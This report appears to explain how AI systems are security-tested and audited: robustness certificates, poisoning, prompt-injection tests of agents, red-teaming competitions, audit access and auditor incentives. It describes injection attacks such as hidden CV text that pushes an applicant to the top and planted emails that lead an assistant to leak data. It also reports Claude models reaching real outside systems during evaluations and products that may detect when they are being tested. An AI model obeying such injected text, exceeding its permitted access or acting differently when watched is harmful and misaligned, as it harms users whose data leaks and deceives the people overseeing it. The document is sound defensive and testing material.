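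Even if all 10,000 copies had produced the same answer, the radius would have been only 1.6, because 10,000 copies can't prove that the probability is exactly 100 per cent. Certifying a larger radius would take more copies or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes the photographs harder to classify.

#### What current methods achieve

Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares recent methods on ImageNet. The table shows the best result at each radius next to the 2019 figures.

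| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best in the comparison by Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 25.2% |

Sun and colleagues' own method, which chooses the noise strength separately for each picture, reached 60.6 per cent at a radius of 0.5. Standard smoothing took them about 14 seconds per picture on a single graphics card, even with the small pictures of CIFAR-10. At that speed, a laboratory could certify 3,000 test photographs in about 12 hours, which is easily manageable.

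The bigger problem for the factory is that the guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, so the provider can't have the laboratory certify the existing product and then sell it unchanged. The product itself has to classify many noisy copies of the input for every part, perhaps 100 each time, and the noise makes it less accurate.

An attack test can overestimate robustness and a certificate can underestimate it, so having both is useful. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports both for a program that looks for attacks in network traffic. In one comparison, none of the attacks succeeded, but the certified accuracy was only 70 per cent. The attacks were fairly weak and had been prepared on a different model, and the certificate was conservative. Cases that the program got wrong without any attack also lower the certified accuracy,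 so the two figures don't quite measure the same thing.

#### Which attacks a certificate leaves out

A robustness certificate covers only changes up to the radius for which it was proved. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each value by only a third of a step on the 0–255 scale. The common L∞ budget allows every value to change by eight steps, which corresponds to an L2 size of up to about 12. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 therefore does not cover most of the changes that an ordinary attack test allows.

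Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that such certificates are also unlikely to cover rotated or shifted pictures and don't address backdoors or model theft. They also warn that a certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. A detector that calls every part "fine" would get a large radius for every photograph, scratched or not. Certified accuracy solves this problem in a laboratory, where the tester knows the right answers, but nobody knows them in the factory. If the supplier has already fooled the detector with an altered photograph, the detector may certify the wrong answer. Attackers can also use the radii to guide their search, so Cullen and colleagues want only trusted people to see them.

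They fear that the word "certified" will lead users to neglect other protection. That worry seems fair for sales brochures, but for a laboratory, a certificate is still the only evidence that rules out a whole family of attacks, as long as the test report specifies the family.

### Poisoned data and poisoned models

In a data-poisoning test, the tester adds harmful records to a copy of the training data, retrains the model and compares it with the original. If a supplier of 2 per cent of all parts poisons the data so that an inspection model overlooks scratches on that supplier's parts, overall accuracy will barely change even if the attack works perfectly. The tester therefore has to measure errors separately for the likely targets of an attack. Even then, a poisoned model may behave normally until an input contains a trigger that only the attacker knows.

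The tester should also check whether the provider would notice the planted records. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024), NIST warns that control over a few dozen training samples can be enough for an attack. If 50 of 50,000 photographs are poisoned and the provider inspects 1,000 at random, there is a 36 per cent chance that it will see none of the poisoned ones, and it may not recognise any it does see. Records of where the data came from are probably more useful than such spot checks. Some training methods provably limit the damage from a fixed number of corrupted records, but the provider then has to argue that no attacker could corrupt more.

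The definitions of these attacks differ slightly. The Act describes data poisoning as manipulation of the training data set, while CEN-CENELEC's draft also includes data that an application looks up during use. For model poisoning, the Act refers to pre-trained components used in training, but AESIA refers mainly to attackers who tamper with the model during an update or while several organisations train it together. The laboratory and the provider should agree on definitions before the test, because a provider could pass under one definition without having considered the attacks covered by another.

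A company that licenses its model, like the one with the hiring program, usually can't retrain it. Its laboratory can still test the checks on incoming components, for example by slipping in tampered files and counting how many get through. If the checks catch all of 60 such files, their miss rate for this kind of tampering is below about 5 per cent by the 3/n rule. As with evasion, this is weak evidence about kinds of tampering that the tester didn't think of.

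### Leaks

In a confidentiality attack, the attacker tries to learn about the training data or the model itself. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For the hiring program, this could reveal to an employer that one of its staff had applied for jobs elsewhere. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs information from the training data. In model extraction, the attacker uses the model's answers to build a copy of it.

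To test for membership inference, the laboratory needs some records that the provider used for training and some that it didn't. Suppose there are 5,000 of each, and the attack identifies 50 of the training records with certainty but does no better than chance on the other 9,950. Its overall accuracy is only 50.25 per cent, even though it has revealed that 50 people's records were used for training. Jung and Szyller note that early evaluations of such attacks underestimated the risk by reporting averages, and that later ones concentrate on unusual records and confident guesses. The tester should therefore count how many people the attack identifies with high confidence, and how often those confident guesses are wrong.

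In an extraction test, the tester builds a copy of the model by querying it, then measures how often the copy gives the same answer as the original and how many queries it took to build. The model could pass if a useful copy takes more queries than the provider lets any customer send. The result also matters for evasion, because an attacker with a good copy can search for adversarial examples on it for as long as they like without the provider noticing.

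### Model flaws

Model flaws are the vaguest item in the Act's list. AESIA describes them as defects in the model, or errors in its integration, that third parties can exploit. An attacker can use such a flaw without having planted anything. For instance, if the hiring program has learned to prefer long CVs, applicants who notice can move up the ranking by padding theirs.

There is no general formula for finding such defects. The tester can look for features that influence the result more than they should, change them one at a time and measure how far an applicant moves up. It also makes sense to give a few inventive people a fixed number of days to find other defects. A pass then means only that these people found nothing serious in that time, so the report should include who they were and how long they looked.

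### What TÜV AUSTRIA assesses

To assess robustness against adversarial examples, TÜV AUSTRIA first examines the provider's possible attack routes, which generally requires a meaningful measure of distance between inputs. It then assesses possible defences and their feasibility. Finally, it tests the model against up-to-date attack algorithms that suit the product and its domain. If the provider has built in a defence, TÜV AUSTRIA also assesses how much robustness it adds.

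This order is sensible because it ties the distance and the budget to a realistic attacker before anyone runs an attack. But it covers only evasion, and Schweighofer and colleagues leave data poisoning, privacy attacks and the misuse of models to future work. A provider with a good result would still need evidence on the other attacks listed in Article 15(5).

### The draft standard prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard covers the Act's whole list. The public enquiry on the draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft deals only with weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards and laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act.

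The provider starts with the product's circumstances: its purpose, its surroundings and the assets worth protecting. It then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, selects measures against them, tests these and documents the whole process. For each class of attack, the draft has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. For poisoned photographs, the car maker's provider might

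- accept training data only from known sources (prevent)
- look for suspicious labels (detect)
- stop using the affected model (respond)
- train it again on clean data (resolve)
- have a worker check some accepted parts, so that a missed attack does less damage (control).

The draft also lists tests for resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of models or algorithms, along with red-team tests that combine several of them. It has a separate heading for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge in adversarial tests.

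According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution adequately achieves a vulnerability-related goal. The assessor would therefore decide on one control at a time, not on whether the product is secure overall. If the goal were to detect altered photographs and the control were a filter, for example, the assessor would check that the risk behind the goal, the test of the filter and the acceptance criterion fit together. If the provider had tested the filter only against attackers who didn't know it existed, the assessor would have good grounds to object, because many defences have failed against attackers who knew about them.

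Much would still depend on judgement, because the appropriate level of security varies with the product's purpose and surroundings. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. The assessor then has to evaluate that justification instead of a test result. CEN-CENELEC also state that the measures can't guarantee protection against all attacks.

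### The German AIC4 catalogue

Germany's federal office for information security, the BSI, took a more modest approach for AI services in the cloud. Its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, or AIC4, supplements its general catalogue for cloud security, C5. Providers must include AI-specific attacks in their risk management, analyse the possible consequences of poor robustness and put safeguards in place. The audit report describes what kind of robustness the service offers and where its limits are, and customers decide whether that is enough for their use.

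AIC4 is voluntary and has no certification procedure. The BSI neither selects the auditors nor reviews their reports. It has decided not to update the catalogue while international work on test criteria and methods continues. The BSI still considers it an open question how far anyone can audit the robustness of AI.

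## Security tests of language-model applications and agents

An ordinary sentence may be enough to fool an application built on a language model, whereas fooling the scratch detector requires calculating a change to a photograph. For example, a job applicant can add white text to a CV telling the ranking program to put them first. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. It works because the application follows instructions in text that it should have read only as data.

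The attack can work because a language model receives the company's instructions and the CVs as one text, and may treat a sentence in a CV as an instruction. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this as the latest form of an old security problem, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published this work in January 2025.

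A direct injection is one that a user types into a chatbot. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts such an instruction in an email, file or web page that somebody else's application later reads. Agents are the most exposed because they read a lot of text written by strangers and then take actions.

### The same sentence with different permissions

The ranking program can only produce a ranking, so the hidden sentence can at worst move an unqualified applicant to the top. Suppose the company then adds an assistant that reads the recruiters' mail, looks up applicants in the database and sends replies. A hidden sentence could make this assistant email thousands of applicants' details to a stranger, even if it uses the same model as the ranking program. This theft would fail if the assistant could send mail only to colleagues, no matter how easily the model follows a hidden instruction.

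How often attacks on a model succeed depends on the environment in which it runs. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. A supplier's figure for its model is therefore a poor guide to a product's security unless the test conditions match those of the product.

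### A test from permission to report

Before the test, the laboratory and the company agree in writing what the testers may attack, which accounts they may use, and when they must stop. The company can give permission only for its own systems, so the laboratory may also need consent from the cloud host or the model's supplier. The testers should work on an isolated copy with invented applicants, and verify the isolation. In four security evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents.

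The testers then map the application. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a free guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, calls for a list of every agent, tool and data source, and every place where outside text enters. For the recruiting assistant, outside text comes from emails, attachments and perhaps applicants' websites. The testers trace each route from text that a stranger can write to an action that could hurt somebody, and note which permissions the assistant uses. They also check that the controls work in normal use, because otherwise they can't tell whether an attack defeated a control or the control never worked.

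Most of the application is ordinary software, so it also needs a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in. A flaw in the PDF reader might let an attacker take over the server without involving the model. The document search needs its own test, in which the testers log in as one employer and query the search index directly for another employer's applicants. If the index returns any, the search has failed, even if the model would have left them out of its answer.

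To attack the model's behaviour, testers start with known attacks and adapt them to the application and the harm they are looking for. They send each attack by the route that real text would take, for example as an email attachment, so that it passes through the same file reader and filters. They also have to use the same model version, settings and permissions as the product.

Testers need a reliable way to tell whether each attack succeeded, preferably by checking what the application did. If the goal is to extract applicant data, they can set up a mailbox and see whether anything arrives. The assistant's message to the recruiter is unreliable evidence because it may look normal even after a successful attack. Long conversations need separate tests because an application that resists an attack in one exchange may not resist it after ten.

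The laboratory then rates the severity of its findings. The OWASP AI Exchange's factors include how far the application acts without human approval and whether the effect lasts into later sessions, can spread to other agents and can be undone. An attack that leaks the whole database in one run out of 50 is more urgent than one that produces rude replies in every run.

After the company has fixed the problems, the laboratory repeats the attacks. If an attack used to succeed in 10 per cent of runs, it would fail ten times in a row 35 per cent of the time even if nothing had been fixed. It takes 29 consecutive failures to bring that probability below 5 per cent. The testers should also vary the wording of the attacks, because a filter that blocks one exact sentence may miss a reworded version. They should then repeat the functional tests in case the filter now rejects honest applicants' CVs.

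The test report should give success rates instead of a single pass or fail, the steps needed to reproduce each finding, and a list of what the testers left out. OWASP AI Exchange treats these omissions as findings in their own right. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large number of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated. Grouping attacks that exploit the same weakness is therefore more informative than counting them.

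### What OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and ETSI contribute

Most of the procedure above comes from the OWASP AI Exchange. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) adds repeatable test cases for the application, model, infrastructure and data layers. It also covers bias and misinformation, so a laboratory can use it for more than security testing.

The US non-profit MITRE maintains MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the goals and techniques of people who attack AI systems. In September 2025 it contained 15 goals, 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). It labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it, so testers can separate attacks that have worked in research from the rest. In May 2026 MITRE announced an expansion that focused largely on agents and language models (MITRE, 2026).

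A laboratory can use the catalogue to check whether it has missed a type of attack, and to describe its findings in terms that other laboratories know. It can also look for steps that many attacks share, because a control at such a step could stop several of them. MITRE did this for OpenClaw, an agent that works without continuous human oversight.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers to security-test every system before release and to give it only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. It recommends that they use independent testers with relevant skills, and that they test again after a major update as though the model were new. A company can therefore meet all the mandatory provisions without hiring an outside laboratory. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, so the laboratory and the company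 have to choose one.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A stranger who emails the recruiting assistant can try again tomorrow. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for the model from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38 per cent in ten attempts and 99 per cent in 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent.

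The measured rates can fall below the formula because scenarios differ in difficulty. If half the scenarios withstand every attack and each attempt succeeds 9.4 per cent of the time in the other half, the average success rate for one attempt is still 4.7 per cent. After ten attempts, the attacker has succeeded in 31 per cent of scenarios, and further attempts cannot raise this above 50 per cent. Using the average in the formula overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts whenever the chance of success differs between scenarios.

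Real attackers also learn from their failures, which has the opposite effect. The tenth attempt may be much better than the first, in which case the formula's figure is too low. A laboratory that has measured only single attempts can't calculate the success rate over 100 attempts, so it has to run them.

The number of attempts testers should allow depends on the product. An applicant can easily send hundreds of emails under different names. If the company blocks senders after three suspicious messages, the attacker gets fewer tries, and the testers should check that the block works. The most useful report gives the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts, so that the company can see how much a limit would reduce successful attacks.

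### What tests of agents have found

For the January 2025 evaluation, CAISI used AgentDojo, a free framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and comes across text meant to divert it to a harmful one. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was then among the models most resistant to such attacks.

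The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded in 81 per cent of cases. This is a fair result because the attackers had not fitted their text to the tasks used for testing. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

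CAISI examined five harmful tasks more closely. The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt at each task and 80 per cent with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, 25 attempts would be practically certain to succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately. Stealing and deleting a user's largest files had a low success rate, but would do far more damage than sending a harmless email.

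#### The public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents based on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. Automated judges assessed the results, and human experts handled appeals. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

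In Zou and colleagues' results, about 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. The average success rate they report is higher, at 12.7 per cent, because it is calculated per user session, and a session can presumably contain several attempts. The denominator is therefore worth checking in any such figure. Measured per session, indirect injections succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct ones 5.7 per cent, so a laboratory that tests only the chat window may miss the more dangerous route.

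Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most came close to 100 per cent with ten attempts.

The next competition dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user did not reveal it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the message.

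Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5 per cent of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5 per cent. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. These rates would be much higher if attacks did not have to stay hidden to count as successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and it matters little to a company whose database has been stolen whether the assistant mentioned it.

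The two competitions used different scenarios, models, denominators and definitions of success, so their results don't show that agents became much safer in the months between them. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less. The rates aren't a guaranteed maximum, though, because a more skilled attacker with the same knowledge could have done better.

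The reruns after the competition are more useful to a laboratory. Forty-four attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 to 81 per cent of tries on each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A collection of attacks that have beaten well-defended models is therefore a better starting point than a larger collection that has beaten only weaker ones. Many successful attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model, so a tester who tries each attack once will miss some that work.

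Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the test, helped write the paper. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and gave the full data to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, which makes favouritism less likely. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions because people keep looking for attacks that a fixed test doesn't contain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports further rounds up to August 2026.

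#### Newer models and attackers who adapt

The best models now withstand most of the 2025 attacks. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that 0.1 per cent of single attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Zou and colleagues' benchmark, and that the rate stayed near zero at 100 attempts.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows that an agent can be much more vulnerable to adapted attacks than its score on known attacks suggests. The researchers tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with prepared injections. They then revised each injection in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table gives the results for four of the agents, and its third column gives the formula's result for 64 independent attempts.

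| Model behind the agent | Prepared injection, one attempt | Formula for 64 attempts | Measured, up to 64 revised attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |

GPT-5.5 appeared four times as safe as Sonnet 5 against the prepared injections but was twice as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 to the revised ones. The formula's results are far too high for Sonnet 5 and far too low for GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5. Studies of attackers who adapt to a defence imply that testing an application with a fixed list of attacks mainly shows whether it resists those attacks, and may greatly understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

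All these figures come from agents in test environments, and a finished product may have further filters around the model. Such safeguards help, though not always by much. In VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, they cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent.

### What a security report can support

A laboratory can truthfully report that two testers spent ten days on version 3.2 of the assistant, found six vulnerabilities and confirmed that the company had fixed five. The company can show customers this report as evidence of effort and specific repairs, but not as proof that there are no other vulnerabilities. In the competition on indirect injection, the number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Commercial tests usually stop when the budget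 is spent, which doesn't show that the testers have found every vulnerability.

Ordinary software enforces the assistant's permissions, so testers can check them without the model. They send forbidden requests straight to the part of the system that grants access, as if the model had already followed an attacker's instruction, and see whether it refuses them. If the assistant has four user roles and 30 possible actions, a script can try all 120 combinations. The access software may still have a bug that these requests don't trigger, but this is far more manageable than trying every sentence an attacker might write.

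The company has to enforce a rule such as "never send data to outside addresses" in the mail system. If the rule exists only in the model's instructions, it doesn't count as a control of this kind, because an injection may override it. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences in the system around the model, including designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what the agent does next.

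Permissions can't prevent the misuse of actions that the application needs for its job. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted message makes the assistant mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An email assistant may well need permission to do both. The company could require a person to approve every action, but people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them, and OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to try to exploit that fatigue.

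Permissions do little to stop an attacker who only wants a wrong answer. In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks that aimed only to change the agent's answer succeeded in 41 per cent of cases against Sonnet 5, compared with 8 per cent for attacks that had to change something in the application. The ranking program only produces answers, and it has to be able to put an applicant first. The company therefore still depends on measured attack success rates, and on recruiters who read the CVs themselves, to deal with the CV containing white text.

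## What the tester can see, and who pays

Several of the tests described so far need the provider's help. A laboratory that has only a customer's login for the recruiting assistant can send it emails with hidden instructions, but it can't query the search index directly or see which permissions the assistant used. The provider decides how much the laboratory can see and usually pays for the testing, and both affect how far an outsider can rely on the result.

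### What each kind of access can support

The table lists four kinds of access a laboratory might have to the hiring program, each with an invented example of a finding it makes possible.

| Access | What the laboratory can do | Finding it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit CVs and read the rankings | The program wrongly rejected 4 per cent of the qualified applicants in a random sample |
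| Logs and documents | See what text the file reader extracted, which version ran and what the company's own tests found | Most of these errors began in the file reader |
| Data | Search the training data and the records of past decisions | No applicant in the test sample was also in the training data |
| Model parameters | Calculate attacks, examine the model's internal values, retrain it | The strongest known attack moved 12 per cent of unqualified applicants into the top ten |

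Queries are the one kind of access a tester can't do without. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that the same training data can produce very different models, depending on the training settings and even the starting values. Two hiring programs trained on the same CVs may therefore treat the same applicant differently. The tester has to query the program on sale to learn how it behaves, because reading about its data or training method won't show this. Queries also let the tester try kinds of CVs that no employer has yet received.

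Querying a product doesn't show why its developers built it as they did. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company detected the problem only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Somebody who queried the feed might have noticed a lot of angry posts, but an auditor with the formula could have asked the company in 2017 to justify the factor of five.

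### Are queries enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers can't audit an AI system rigorously if they can only send it queries. Nobody can try every possible input, so testers choose the ones that seem relevant and miss failures that only a strange input triggers. If somebody has poisoned a CV-ranking model so that applicants who mention a certain invented conference come first, testing it on 3,000 ordinary CVs won't reveal the problem. Testers limited to queries also can't examine the model and its filters separately. Asking the program for its reasons helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached the answer.

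A tester with access to the model's parameters can run white-box attacks, and Casper and colleagues point out that many query-based attacks are slower substitutes for these. The tester can also change the model's internal values directly, which may expose failures that are hard to reach through the input. Another option is to retrain the model on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability the developers suppressed comes back.

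A tester can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. To show that it doesn't, a tester limited to queries can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internal values whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the chatbot won't adapt to the user's views. A laboratory could use the same method to look for applicants' sex in the hiring program. It would probably find it, since CVs contain many clues, and would then still have to test whether the ranking depends on it.

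Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms from the outside, rejected the whole argument in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). Her audits use all the historical data she can get, so they show how a system treated real people without relying on the auditor's guesses about which inputs matter. She thinks auditors should find out whether something is going wrong and engineers should locate and fix the fault, and that an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. She doesn't care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

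This is convincing when the question is whether a hiring program that has been in use for years puts women at a disadvantage. But a new product has no such history, and attackers send inputs that a product's history doesn't contain. O'Neil's audits also rely on company records, so they need more than query access. Both sides have a professional stake, since O'Neil sells black-box audits and three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models.

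Providers who license a model from another company usually can't give testers its parameters, but their logs, prompts and documents are normally enough to test whether the application works. Casper and colleagues want every audit report to state what access the auditors had, and a buyer should distrust a report that doesn't.

### Secrets, leaks and cost

Providers have legitimate reasons to limit testers' access. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and warn that overly broad access could help competitors or attackers. Google went further when it lobbied the EU on the draft AI Act in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

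They propose several compromises. Testers could use a remote interface to run their calculations on the provider's servers without being able to copy the parameters. Such an interface is hard to design because its outputs can reveal the parameters. If a tester sees that a value of 3 entered a connection in the network and 1.5 came out, they know that the connection's parameter is 0.5, and with enough such results they could reconstruct the model. Another option is to give testers full access to a mock model with mock data. They would use these to write tests for the provider to run on the real model and data, but they would have to trust the provider to run the tests unchanged.

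Testers can also work in a secure room on the provider's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work inside nuclear facilities, but somebody has to pay for the travel and the room. For a small maker of hiring software, a locked-down laptop in a meeting room would probably be enough. Confidentiality contracts like those financial auditors sign cover what the testers remember after they leave. Casper and colleagues suspect that a developer's own staff pose a greater risk of leaks than the testers do, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

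Giving a laboratory more access can lower the cost of testing. To retrain a model, the laboratory needs settings that the developers may have spent weeks or months finding. If it receives those settings along with the code, it doesn't have to repeat that work.

### How a provider can mislead a tester

The simplest trick is to submit a better version than the one on sale. The laboratory can guard against this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code. The laboratory calculates the hash of everything that affects the results, including the program, the model, the prompts and the settings, and prints it in the test report. An employer that installs the program can then check that its copy gives the same code.

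If the program runs on the provider's servers, the employer can't calculate the hash and has to trust the provider. If the application uses a licensed model over the internet, even the provider may not know that the supplier has changed something. Each update also changes the hash, so the company needs a rule for which updates require a new test.

A hash doesn't help if the program can detect that it is being tested, for instance because 2,000 CVs arrive in one night from the laboratory's account. The laboratory should therefore also buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat part of the test unannounced, with the provider's general consent in the contract. Suppose the program made errors on 100 of 2,000 cases in the laboratory (5 per cent) and on 30 of 300 cases drawn in the same way through the customer account (10 per cent). A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100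 tests. The provider has to explain it, though the cause may be an innocent update.

Providers can also tune a product to tests they know. Casper and colleagues note that a developer can change a system's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. This needn't be dishonest, since engineers tend to fix the failures they are shown. A laboratory can measure the effect by mixing old and secret cases and comparing the error rates. If the hiring program fails 5 of 500 cases from last year's test and 60 of 500 secret ones, its overall error rate is 6.5 per cent, but customers should expect 12 per cent.

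All these precautions assume that the laboratory wants to catch its client out.

### An experiment with auditors' pay

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have an outside firm measure their pollution every year. The factory chooses the auditor and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a two-year programme with four changes:

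- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings in unannounced visits, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to these back-checks earned more: 52,500 rupees per audit for the more accurate half and 35,000 for the worst quarter.

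Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely put a factory below the legal limit. Many of these were just below it, where they would attract little attention. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably did not take all of them.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully where they had been assigned, so honest firms replacing dishonest ones can't explain the result.

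Factories in the programme group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the penalties, since truthful reports changed behaviour only where the regulator acted on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases in which pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases just above the limit.

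The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues expect higher pay alone to do little, because an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately. The back-checks are inexpensive because few are needed. If 20 per cent of readings are checked, an auditor who invents readings on ten occasions has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them checked.

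#### Would it work for AI?

Gujarat already had the safeguards people usually propose for auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited them to 15 factories a year, made factories change audit firms after three years and could strike off firms that cheated. Accrediting and rotating AI testers may help, but similar rules in Gujarat did not stop widespread false reporting while factories chose and paid their own auditors.

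The problem also arises outside Indian factories. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of credit ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Back-checks should be easier for software than for pollution. A chimney's emissions change from week to week, but a second laboratory can run a frozen copy of the hiring program on the same CVs. The two laboratories' results can be compared as long as both define an error the same way.

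Other parts transfer less well. In Gujarat the law set the limits, and the reports went to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. An AI provider sets most of its own thresholds, and the test report usually goes to the provider. Random assignment also works better among interchangeable firms than among a few specialists, since a laboratory that is good at testing face recognition may be poor at testing hiring software. Duflo and colleagues say their results may not apply to other sectors. Nobody knows how common misleading AI test reports are, which is another reason not to expect an 80 per cent drop in them.

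### New York's compulsory bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to have had an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the past year, and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios. If the tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool after publishing a poor result.

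Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audit reports and required applicant notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Nobody can say how many of the others broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same tool can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their procedures.

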